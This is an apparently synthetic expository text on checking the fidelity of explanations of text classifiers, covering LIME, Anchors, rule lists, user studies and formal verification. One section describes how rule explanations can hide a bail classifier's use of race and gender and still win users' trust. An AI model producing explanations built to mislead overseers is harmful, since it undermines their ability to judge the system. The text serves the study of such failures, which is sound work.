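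Lopardo and Garreau also tested a logistic regression model with a coefficient of 5 for *good*, -1 for *love* and 0 for all other words. LIME gave weight to both words, while Anchors returned only *good*. They consider the anchor correct because only *good* supports the positive prediction. However, an anchor can't show that *love* counts against a film, which someone checking the model for mistakes would still want to know.

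To measure the disagreement on real reviews, they used logistic regression models, where each word's contribution is its coefficient times its TF-IDF weight. Their index is the same kind of overlap score as in *A Sea of Words*. It compares the words in each anchor with an equal number of the words that contribute most. They scored LIME's top words the same way.

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
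| LIME, overlap | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors, overlap | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIME, seconds per review | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors, seconds per review | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

LIME is clearly better at finding the words that contribute most, but Anchors isn't designed to find them. Suppose a review contains *superb*, *excellent* and *wonderful*, which contribute 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, and any one of them is enough for a positive prediction. Anchors may return any of the three. If it returns *excellent*, the explanation is true, but its overlap with the top word, *superb*, is zero. A one-word anchor can only score 0 or 1, so a tiny difference in contribution can decide the score.

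The test also suits LIME because LIME fits a weighted sum and the classifier is a weighted sum. A test that kept each method's chosen words fixed and counted how often the prediction stayed the same would suit Anchors, which searches for words with that property. Part of Anchors' low score on IMDB (0.22) probably comes instead from its near-random choice of anchors when the classifier is confident.

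### A wider comparison, with users

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared a larger group of methods on 50,000 IMDB film reviews, half of them positive. They explained a linear support vector classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, rather than a neural network. The classifier labelled 86.3% of the 10,000 test reviews correctly. They fitted global surrogates, some that give each word a weight and others made of rules, and measured fidelity as agreement with the classifier.

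| Surrogate | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (word weights) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes (word weights) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree (20 rules) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BRCG (one or two Boolean rules) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | too slow |
| Random rules | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. That is true for this classifier, but the comparison favored logistic regression. Like the classifier, logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, so it could copy the classifier almost exactly. The tree had to approximate a sum over as many as 10,000 words with 20 rules. Logistic regression might be much less accurate at copying a neural network that combines words in other ways. A surrogate with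 10,000 weights is also hardly easier to read than the original.

The paper has no common measure of fidelity for explanations of single predictions. It scores LIME by how well the weights of removed words predict the change in the classifier's output, and the correlation was 0.92 with 10,000 words. It scores Anchors by how often its rules are correct, and the average over 50 anchors was 65%. The published formula divides by the number of all reviews, but rules that cover 7% of the reviews can't be correct on 65% of them, so the figure presumably refers to the covered reviews. If so, it is far below the 95% that Anchors requires on altered copies of a review. With 1,000 words, SHAP took 40 seconds per explanation, compared with about one second for LIME. With 10,000 words, SHAP needed more than 64 GB of memory.

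The researchers then recruited 42 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants were fluent in English and had at least a secondary education. They judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations from four methods. They also rated the four explanations of one review from 1 to 5 and chose the explanation they trusted most for another review.

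| Explanation | Type | Mean satisfaction | Most trusted (39 valid votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global word weights | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | global rules | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | local rule | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | local word scores | 2.55 | 2 |

Global explanations received 36 of the 39 votes, but response times improved most with the anchors. Cesarini and colleagues conclude that local explanations and rules are more useful in practice, meaning that they helped people classify reviews faster themselves. An anchor of one or two words is quick to read and can reveal the answer, which would save time even if it didn't help anyone understand the classifier. The study reports response times but not how many answers were right.

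### Predicting what the network will do

Hase and Bansal used a more demanding test, which measured whether explanations help people predict a network's output. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The text classifier was an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions, and it classified 80.9% of test sentences correctly. A second classifier predicted people's incomes from tabular records.

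In one test, participants saw 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new examples. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the other test, they saw a sentence, the network's prediction for it and an altered version of the sentence. They predicted the output for the altered version twice, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

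The design prevents several kinds of misleading results. Participants never saw explanations of the texts whose outputs they had to predict, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answer. In the first test, the network was right on half the texts, so a participant who judged sentiment perfectly but learned nothing about the network would predict only half its outputs correctly. Participants also had to answer every question, even when an anchor's words were missing from the new text.

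On text, participants predicted the network's output correctly 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. The table shows the change afterwards.

| Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | ± 9.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | ± 9.4 |
| Counterfactual path | -1.9 | ± 13.3 |
| Similar training example (prototype) | +3.7 | ± 9.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | ± 11.1 |

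None of these changes is statistically significant. The intervals are wide (anchors could have raised accuracy by 11 points or lowered it by almost 8), so the study can't rank the methods on text or show that they are useless. LIME did raise accuracy on the income records by 11.3 points, and prototypes helped with altered inputs when Hase and Bansal pooled text and tables. But the paper makes twenty such comparisons, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

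The "bittersweet" sentence shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. Its anchor was the single word *bittersweet*, which the altered sentence replaced with *teary*. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction, which was negative. LIME did not help either. Its five words each had a weight below 0.04 and its baseline was 0.91, which suggested that changing a few words would make little difference. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the output correctly. They needed to know which words were necessary for the original prediction, but an anchor identifies words that are sufficient for it.

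Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On text, LIME averaged 4.8 and Anchors 3.9, but higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 points. This is a reason for caution about satisfaction scores like those Cesarini and colleagues collected.

*Proto-lm* (2023) describes a later test of the same ability, on film-review sentiment and on whether a sentence answers a question. The test compared explanations based on similar training examples with LIME and two gradient methods, using three annotators per example. The annotators saw explanations of the outputs they had to reproduce, so this test, unlike Hase and Bansal's, doesn't separate understanding the model from reading off the answer. Neither experiment included a global rule list, so neither tested whether reading the fifteen electronics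 rules would help someone predict how the newsgroup network classifies a new post. The first of Hase and Bansal's tests would suit that question well.

### Learning readable rules from the labels

Someone who wants a classifier with readable reasons can learn rules directly from the labelled texts and use them as the classifier, so they may not need to explain a network. Fidelity is then no longer an issue, because there is no separate model that the rules have to match. The usual objection is that such rules are less accurate, but recent work with language models has narrowed the gap.

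Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, present CLIPPER. One of the three, William Cohen, designed RIPPER, and CLIPPER builds on its successor SLIPPER. In each round, CLIPPER shows a language model up to 100 labelled texts, favouring those that the existing rules handle badly, and asks it to write one rule as a short program. It then tests the rule on all the training texts and, if it keeps the rule, gives it the weight

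```
α = ½ × log( (p + ε) / (q + ε) )
```

where *p* and *q* are the total weights of the covered texts inside and outside the class, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To classify a new text, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the matching rules and a default value. The result is a scorecard whose entries are rules, and it runs without the language model.

With 750 training texts, CLIPPER's average error on five spam and sentiment tasks was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best of the other tree and rule learners. When the language model could test only for the presence of words, as SLIPPER does, the error was 16.4%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lower error to the model's knowledge of language. Because the model may also have seen these old public data sets during training, they tested CLIPPER on economics abstracts whose labels appeared after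 its training ended. CLIPPER's advantage there was smaller, with an error of 6.9% against SLIPPER's 8.4%, and it disappeared when the model could test only for the presence of words, which raised the error to 9.0%.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) uses a language model to write a set of rules and then repair them. The system groups the rules' mistakes, requests changes and accepts only those that pass a check on held-out examples. When rules of equal priority conflict, the system uses the one with the higher held-out precision, corrected for small counts based on the Wilson interval.

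Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER and RuleChef on bank customers' questions, sorted into five types. With 200 training questions, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test questions, and the researchers assigned the rest to the most common type. RuleChef can leave such questions to another model, so its 39.7% error measures how well its rules work as a complete classifier, not how precise they are.

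EXTC, the system in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, learns rules written as ordinary sentences. One rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if discharged while the disease is unstable, and lists exceptions. Only a language model can apply such a rule. On hospital readmissions, a large model following the rulebook reached an F-score of 0.597, below the 0.630 of a small network trained directly on the labels. EXTC then trained a small model on the large one's reasoning and improved it further, reaching 0.652. The paper reports that this final model still follows the rules, but the model no longer uses the rulebook as input, so this is a claim about fidelity and needs the same evidence as it would for any other surrogate.

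None of these systems, when trained on labels, explains why an existing network made its decisions, even if the new rules are as accurate as the network. The hospital network that Sushil and colleagues studied seems to have relied partly on a form field that already contained the diagnosis. New rules might avoid that shortcut and classify better, but nobody would learn from them that the old network had used it, or which past decisions depended on it.

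RuleChef also has an "observation mode", which extracts rules from an existing model by using that model's outputs as the labels. A rule's held-out precision then measures agreement with that model. The language model's background knowledge could be a handicap here, because it favours conditions that make sense for the task, and a classifier may rely on ones that don't. The newsgroup network, for example, assigned every post containing *18084tm* to space. A language model might notice such a string among the examples but would have no other reason to propose it.

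## When an extracted rule deserves trust

A reader may trust a rule to predict what the network will do, to identify the conditions the network relies on, or to show that the network classifies documents for acceptable reasons. The counts printed beside a rule are evidence of how well it predicts the network's output, much weaker evidence of whether the network relies on the rule's conditions, and no evidence of whether the network's reasons are acceptable.

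### Prediction, reliance and soundness

Suppose a network assigns a post to electronics whenever it contains *radio*, and *shack* has no effect on its output. If *shack* never occurs without *radio* in a collection of posts, the rule "shack = 1, therefore electronics" still predicts the network's output correctly every time. A rule can also accurately describe a network that relies on poor evidence. The sepsis-detection network at the hospital seems to have relied partly on a form field in which a doctor had already written the diagnosis. A rule about that field can be accurate, but the network would still be of little use for a patient nobody had diagnosed.

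A rule can use a feature that the network's output depends on and still predict that output badly. For example, the rule "if a review contains *good*, the prediction is positive" fails when the network treats reviews that also contain *not* differently. A poor rule list isn't evidence against the network, since the rule learner may have failed to describe it.

High agreement doesn't show that a scorecard's weights describe how a classifier combines its evidence. *J-Miner* refitted its scorecards' weights to the true labels instead of the classifiers' predictions, keeping the same 16 variables, and average agreement with the classifiers fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%. On sarcasm, the refitted weights reproduced 38 of the classifier's 67 mistakes, compared with 37 for the original weights. The classifiers are right about most texts, so weights that do the task well will also predict the classifiers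 well. This result doesn't test the choice of variables, which in both cases came from the classifiers' own predictions and hidden states.

### Low precision and low coverage

Sushil and colleagues recommend judging a newsgroup rule's trustworthiness by its precision, *a*/*b*, and treat a low *b* as a sign that the rule is less general. By precision alone, the rule "idea = 1 and probably = -1" for space (3/3) deserves more trust than "body = 1" for medicine (28/34).

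A rule with low precision misrepresents the network's decisions on some of the documents it covers. The *body* rule covers six posts that the network put in other topics, so for those posts it explains a decision that the network never made. Adding conditions can remove exceptions but usually reduces coverage. The two published sets of lists contain a shorter and a longer version of one cryptography rule, each in second place after a rule that covers 90 posts. The shorter version, "key = 1 and care = 0", matches the network on 49 of the 54 posts it covers. The longer version adds "like = 0" and matches on 37 of 38, so it has four fewer exceptions but explains twelve fewer of the network's decisions.

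A rule with low coverage may be due to chance, since a rule that is right on three posts out of three could have a true precision as low as 29%. Even if the rule is accurate, it describes very little of the network's behaviour. Ten of the twenty space rules cover four posts or fewer. Together they account for 32 of the 331 posts that the network put in space, so a reader who gives every rule equal attention will spend half of it on about a tenth of the decisions. The rule for the word *space* alone accounts for 116 posts.

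Background knowledge can make a rare rule easy to believe. Few readers would doubt "rocket = 1", even though its counts of 2/2 are weaker evidence than 3/3, because a network trained on posts about space has probably learned to associate *rocket* with the topic. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the counts, and it doesn't help with odd-looking rules, which are the most likely to reveal something new.

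A precise rule can reveal a fault even if it covers few posts. The cryptography rule "com = 1 and metzger = 1" (9/9) seems to combine a surname with part of an email address. Another rule, in the second set of lists, requires the first name *david* (13/15). These rules suggest that the network recognises particular contributors, even though Sushil and colleagues had removed headers and signatures from the posts. If so, it may misclassify those people's posts about other subjects. A rule that covers nine posts can't describe the whole network, but a single post that changes class because of a surname is enough to show a fault.

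New texts can be used to test whether the name has this effect. The counts aren't enough, because posts that share a name may also share a subject and vocabulary. One could collect later posts that contain the name, including some on other topics, and see how the network classifies them. If there are too few, one could add *com* and *metzger* to 100 existing posts about space, medicine and electronics and count how many the network reclassifies as cryptography. This test needs a control, because TF-IDF gives any rare word a high weight, which may disturb the prediction whatever the word is. The control would repeat the test on the same posts with an equally rare surname in place of *metzger*. Deleting the name from the nine original posts would then show whether their classification depended on it or whether the remaining words were enough.

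### Rival lists for the same network

Even when a list of rules has good counts, another list might do just as well. To check this, Sushil and colleagues compared the list they had selected with all the lists whose F-scores were within 1% of the best. For both methods of choosing the 1,000 words, they calculated the average share of rules that matched exactly, ignoring order, and the average share of posts that both lists classified the same way.

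| Topic | Rules shared, mutual information | Rules shared, sensitivity analysis | Posts classified alike, mutual information | Posts classified alike, sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 79% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Medicine | 63% | 68% | 96% | 94% |
| Electronics | 52% | 57% | 94% | 93% |
| Cryptography | 50% | 48% | 97% | 97% |

Exact matching would count the two versions of the *key* rule as different, so the 50% figure understates how alike the lists are. But the agreement on posts makes them look more alike than they are, because every list puts most posts in "others". The published electronics list covers 298 posts. If a rival list also covers 298 and the two disagree on 6% of the 1,579 posts, then about one in six of the posts one list puts in electronics is missing from the other.

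Lists with different rules made similar predictions, so the predictions alone don't show why the network chose a class. A post about a satellite may contain *orbit*, *launch* and *nasa*, and a list with a rule for any one of these words will classify it correctly. The F-score depends only on the predicted class, not on which rule produced it, so it can't be used to decide which list better explains the network. That requires testing how the network's output changes when the words in a post are changed.

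Some rules are much more stable than others. The two published space lists come from different selections of words, but their first ten rules test the same words and have identical counts; only the order of *moon* and *solar* differs. These ten rules account for 239 of the network's 331 space decisions. After that, one list has ten more rules, covering 32 posts, and the other has three more, covering 11 posts. Two of those three are close variants of rules in the longer list. Reporting each rule's stability would therefore help, measured as the share of good lists that contain the rule or a close variant.

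### Words that occur together, and texts that change

When two words nearly always occur together, RIPPER usually writes a rule for only one of them, and a trivial difference can determine which. Suppose the network classifies 50 posts containing *shuttle* as space, and 49 of them also contain *nasa*. RIPPER may use *shuttle* because it covers one more post, even if the network responds only to *nasa* and classified the extra post because of some other word. Testing the network on posts that contain only one of the two words would show which one it responds to. If there are no such posts, one can make them by deleting each word in turn. A rule list could also show, beside each rule, other words that occur in nearly all the same posts.

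Such a rule can fail on another body of texts even though the network hasn't changed. In a travel forum, 200 posts might mention a *shuttle*, 150 of them meaning an airport bus. If the network classifies only the other 50 as space, the rule's precision falls from 100% to 25%. Fidelity is an average over a collection of documents, so it can change when the collection does. The J-Miner paper describes its rules as "checkpoint-specific, distribution-bounded approximations", meaning they hold for one trained version of a classifier and one kind of text. Retraining the classifier or changing its inputs is a reason to measure the rule's fidelity again.

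### Rules that hide what a classifier uses

Correlated features also let someone choose which reasons to show. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a classifier's predictions perfectly without using any of the same features. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The classifier tests only the one its users consider unacceptable, and the explanation tests only the other.

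The match doesn't have to be perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani also show that the best rules without the forbidden features disagree with the classifier at most

```
e + 2r + a
```

of the time. Here *e* is the disagreement of the best unrestricted rules, and *r* is the disagreement of the best classifier of any kind that avoids the forbidden features. The last term, *a*, is the extra disagreement from describing that second classifier with permitted rules instead of the best possible ones. If the three are 2%, 1% and 1%, a list that hides the forbidden features can still have a fidelity of at least 95%.

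Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how explanations affect readers' trust in a classifier for bail decisions. The data covered about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features each. In a survey, 47 law students chose race and gender as the features a classifier should most clearly avoid, and previous jail terms and missed court dates as the most relevant. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the two relevant features, and wrote three sets of rules to explain it. They showed each of 41 students either the classifier or one explanation, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

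| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | shown | absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | absent | absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | shown | shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | absent | shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly varied, but the students' trust depended heavily on whether the rules mentioned race and gender, and their written reasons agreed with this. With about ten people per group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between either figure and 10% is too large to dismiss. Although the students had read a warning that the explanations were only correlational, they judged whether the classifier was sound from rules that were only good at predicting its output. Six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how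 the classifier treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

The "black box" in this study was a readable set of rules, not a neural network or a text classifier, so that the researchers could also ask students about the classifier directly. Text probably offers even more substitutes for a forbidden feature. For example, if a classifier of job applications relied on first names, the extracted rules might refer to schools, clubs and sports instead. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) studies the problem in text, using misleading justifications for how a classifier labels reviews.

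Explanations don't always increase trust. In the experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no explanation raised users' reported trust. Explanations lowered trust in a classifier with 97% accuracy. At 76% accuracy, low-fidelity explanations lowered trust significantly but high-fidelity ones did not. At 3%, neither kind made a difference. The bail explanations may have worked because they left out the features that the students were looking for.

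### Searching for a counterexample

Counts show how often a rule failed on the documents someone happened to have. A formal check asks whether it can fail at all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, translate the classifier into a logical formula and ask a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, for an input that meets

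```
the rule's conditions  AND  the classifier's formula  AND  NOT the predicted class
```

If no such input exists, the rule is correct for every possible input. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

One classifier sorts animals into seven classes by adding up scores from small decision trees. For a pit viper, Anchors explains the prediction "reptile" by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian.

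| Class | Feature tested | Pit viper's score | Toad's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | -0.0445 |
| Amphibian | tail | -0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Best of the other five | | -0.0537 | -0.0537 |

The published trees never test for hair or teeth, so half of the anchor's conditions have no effect on the classifier. The anchor also omits the tail, which separates the two animals' amphibian scores. The repaired rule requires no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These conditions keep every other class below the lowest score a reptile can get, so the rule has no exceptions.

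Ignatiev and colleagues repeated the check on larger classifiers of the same type, with 50 trees per class, for five datasets about people and loans. The table shows how many explanations had at least one counterexample anywhere in the input space.

| Data | Cases explained | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Released prisoners | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
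| Reoffending scores | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

The 99% of anchors that failed may still be right most of the time, because one exception is enough to fail, and that exception may be a combination of features that no real person has. Anchors is designed for only about 95% precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues found precisions of 93% or more on unseen real cases from three of the same collections. Rules without exceptions are also longer. For German credit, repair raised the average length from 2.2 conditions to 9.0.

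None of these data sets is text, but La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues later ran a similar check on text networks in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021). They found that letting the words outside the explanation change without limit is too strict, because often the only explanation that passes is the whole text. They therefore let each of those words vary only within a region around its nearest neighbours in the network's embedding space. In their comparison with Anchors, the region covered 15 or 25 neighbours.

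| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

So anchors on text can have very high perturbation precision but almost always have exceptions, even for fairly small changes. However, the experiments used a small selection of texts. The regions also include points that don't correspond to any actual word, so a failure isn't always a sentence that someone could write.

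The same method can test whether a classifier relies on words that shouldn't matter. La Malfa and colleagues fixed every word in a review except people's names and checked whether the prediction could change. It could for a review that began with the names of Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, although the region in this case covered 375 neighbours. They also explained why a network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation included *not* and *dreadful*, and they concluded that the network had missed the double negation, so an explanation that comes with a proof can still describe an unsound decision.

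Formal checks are limited to small networks or small parts of large ones. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) reports that earlier methods could handle a few tens of ReLU units, a common type of hidden unit, and raises that limit to several hundred by restricting how much the input can change. The newsgroup network has 200 such units, so a check might be feasible, though its 30,346 inputs would make it harder. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks explanations of individual circuits and limits each claim to a specified set of inputs. It does not aim to verify whole language models.

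### Checking one published rule

The following checks start with the easiest, so a user can skip the harder ones once a rule fails. The example is the twelfth rule in the published space list, "idea = 1 and probably = -1, therefore space (3/3)".

1. **Put the conditions into plain words.** Both words occur in the post. *Idea* pushes the network towards the topic it predicts and *probably* pushes it away, so *probably* can't be a reason for predicting space. Because the signs depend on the prediction, nobody can apply the rule to a new post without running the network first.

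2. **Put the counts in context.** The rule explains 3 of the network's 331 space decisions. The eleven rules before it cover 246 posts with three mistakes, so on its own its counts could be anything from 3/6 to 246/246. If one deleted it and no later rule covered its posts, the list's F-score would fall only from 0.896 to 0.890.

3. **Look for it in rival lists.** The other published space list doesn't contain it, perhaps because *idea* or *probably* was not among the 1,000 words available. Running the learner again with the same words and different seeds would show how often the rule returns.

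4. **Read the posts.** If all three come from one discussion, they are hardly independent evidence. They may also share a word such as *telescope* that explains the prediction better.

5. **Count again on new posts.** At the same rate, finding 24 matches would take about 12,600 posts. The signs should come from the raw score for space in every post, so that they don't reveal the prediction. It is also worth counting all posts that simply contain both words.

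6. **Change the posts.** Deleting *idea* should lower the score for space, and deleting *probably* should raise it. Deleting other words gives a comparison. Adding both words to posts on other topics would show whether the pair is enough to change a prediction.

7. **Judge the network.** This means comparing its predictions with the true topics and asking whether *idea* is an acceptable reason. Even if all three posts are about space, a network that relied on *idea* would have been right for a poor reason.

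The published evidence is enough for the first two checks and part of the third. It shows that the rule describes three decisions, but not that it predicts decisions about other posts or describes what the network relies on. Sushil and colleagues cite the rule, along with a 4/4 rule for medicine and the electronics rules containing "just = -1", as evidence that function words are often important to the network. The two electronics rules cover 35 posts and are better evidence, but they would also have to pass the fifth check because their signs depend on the prediction too.
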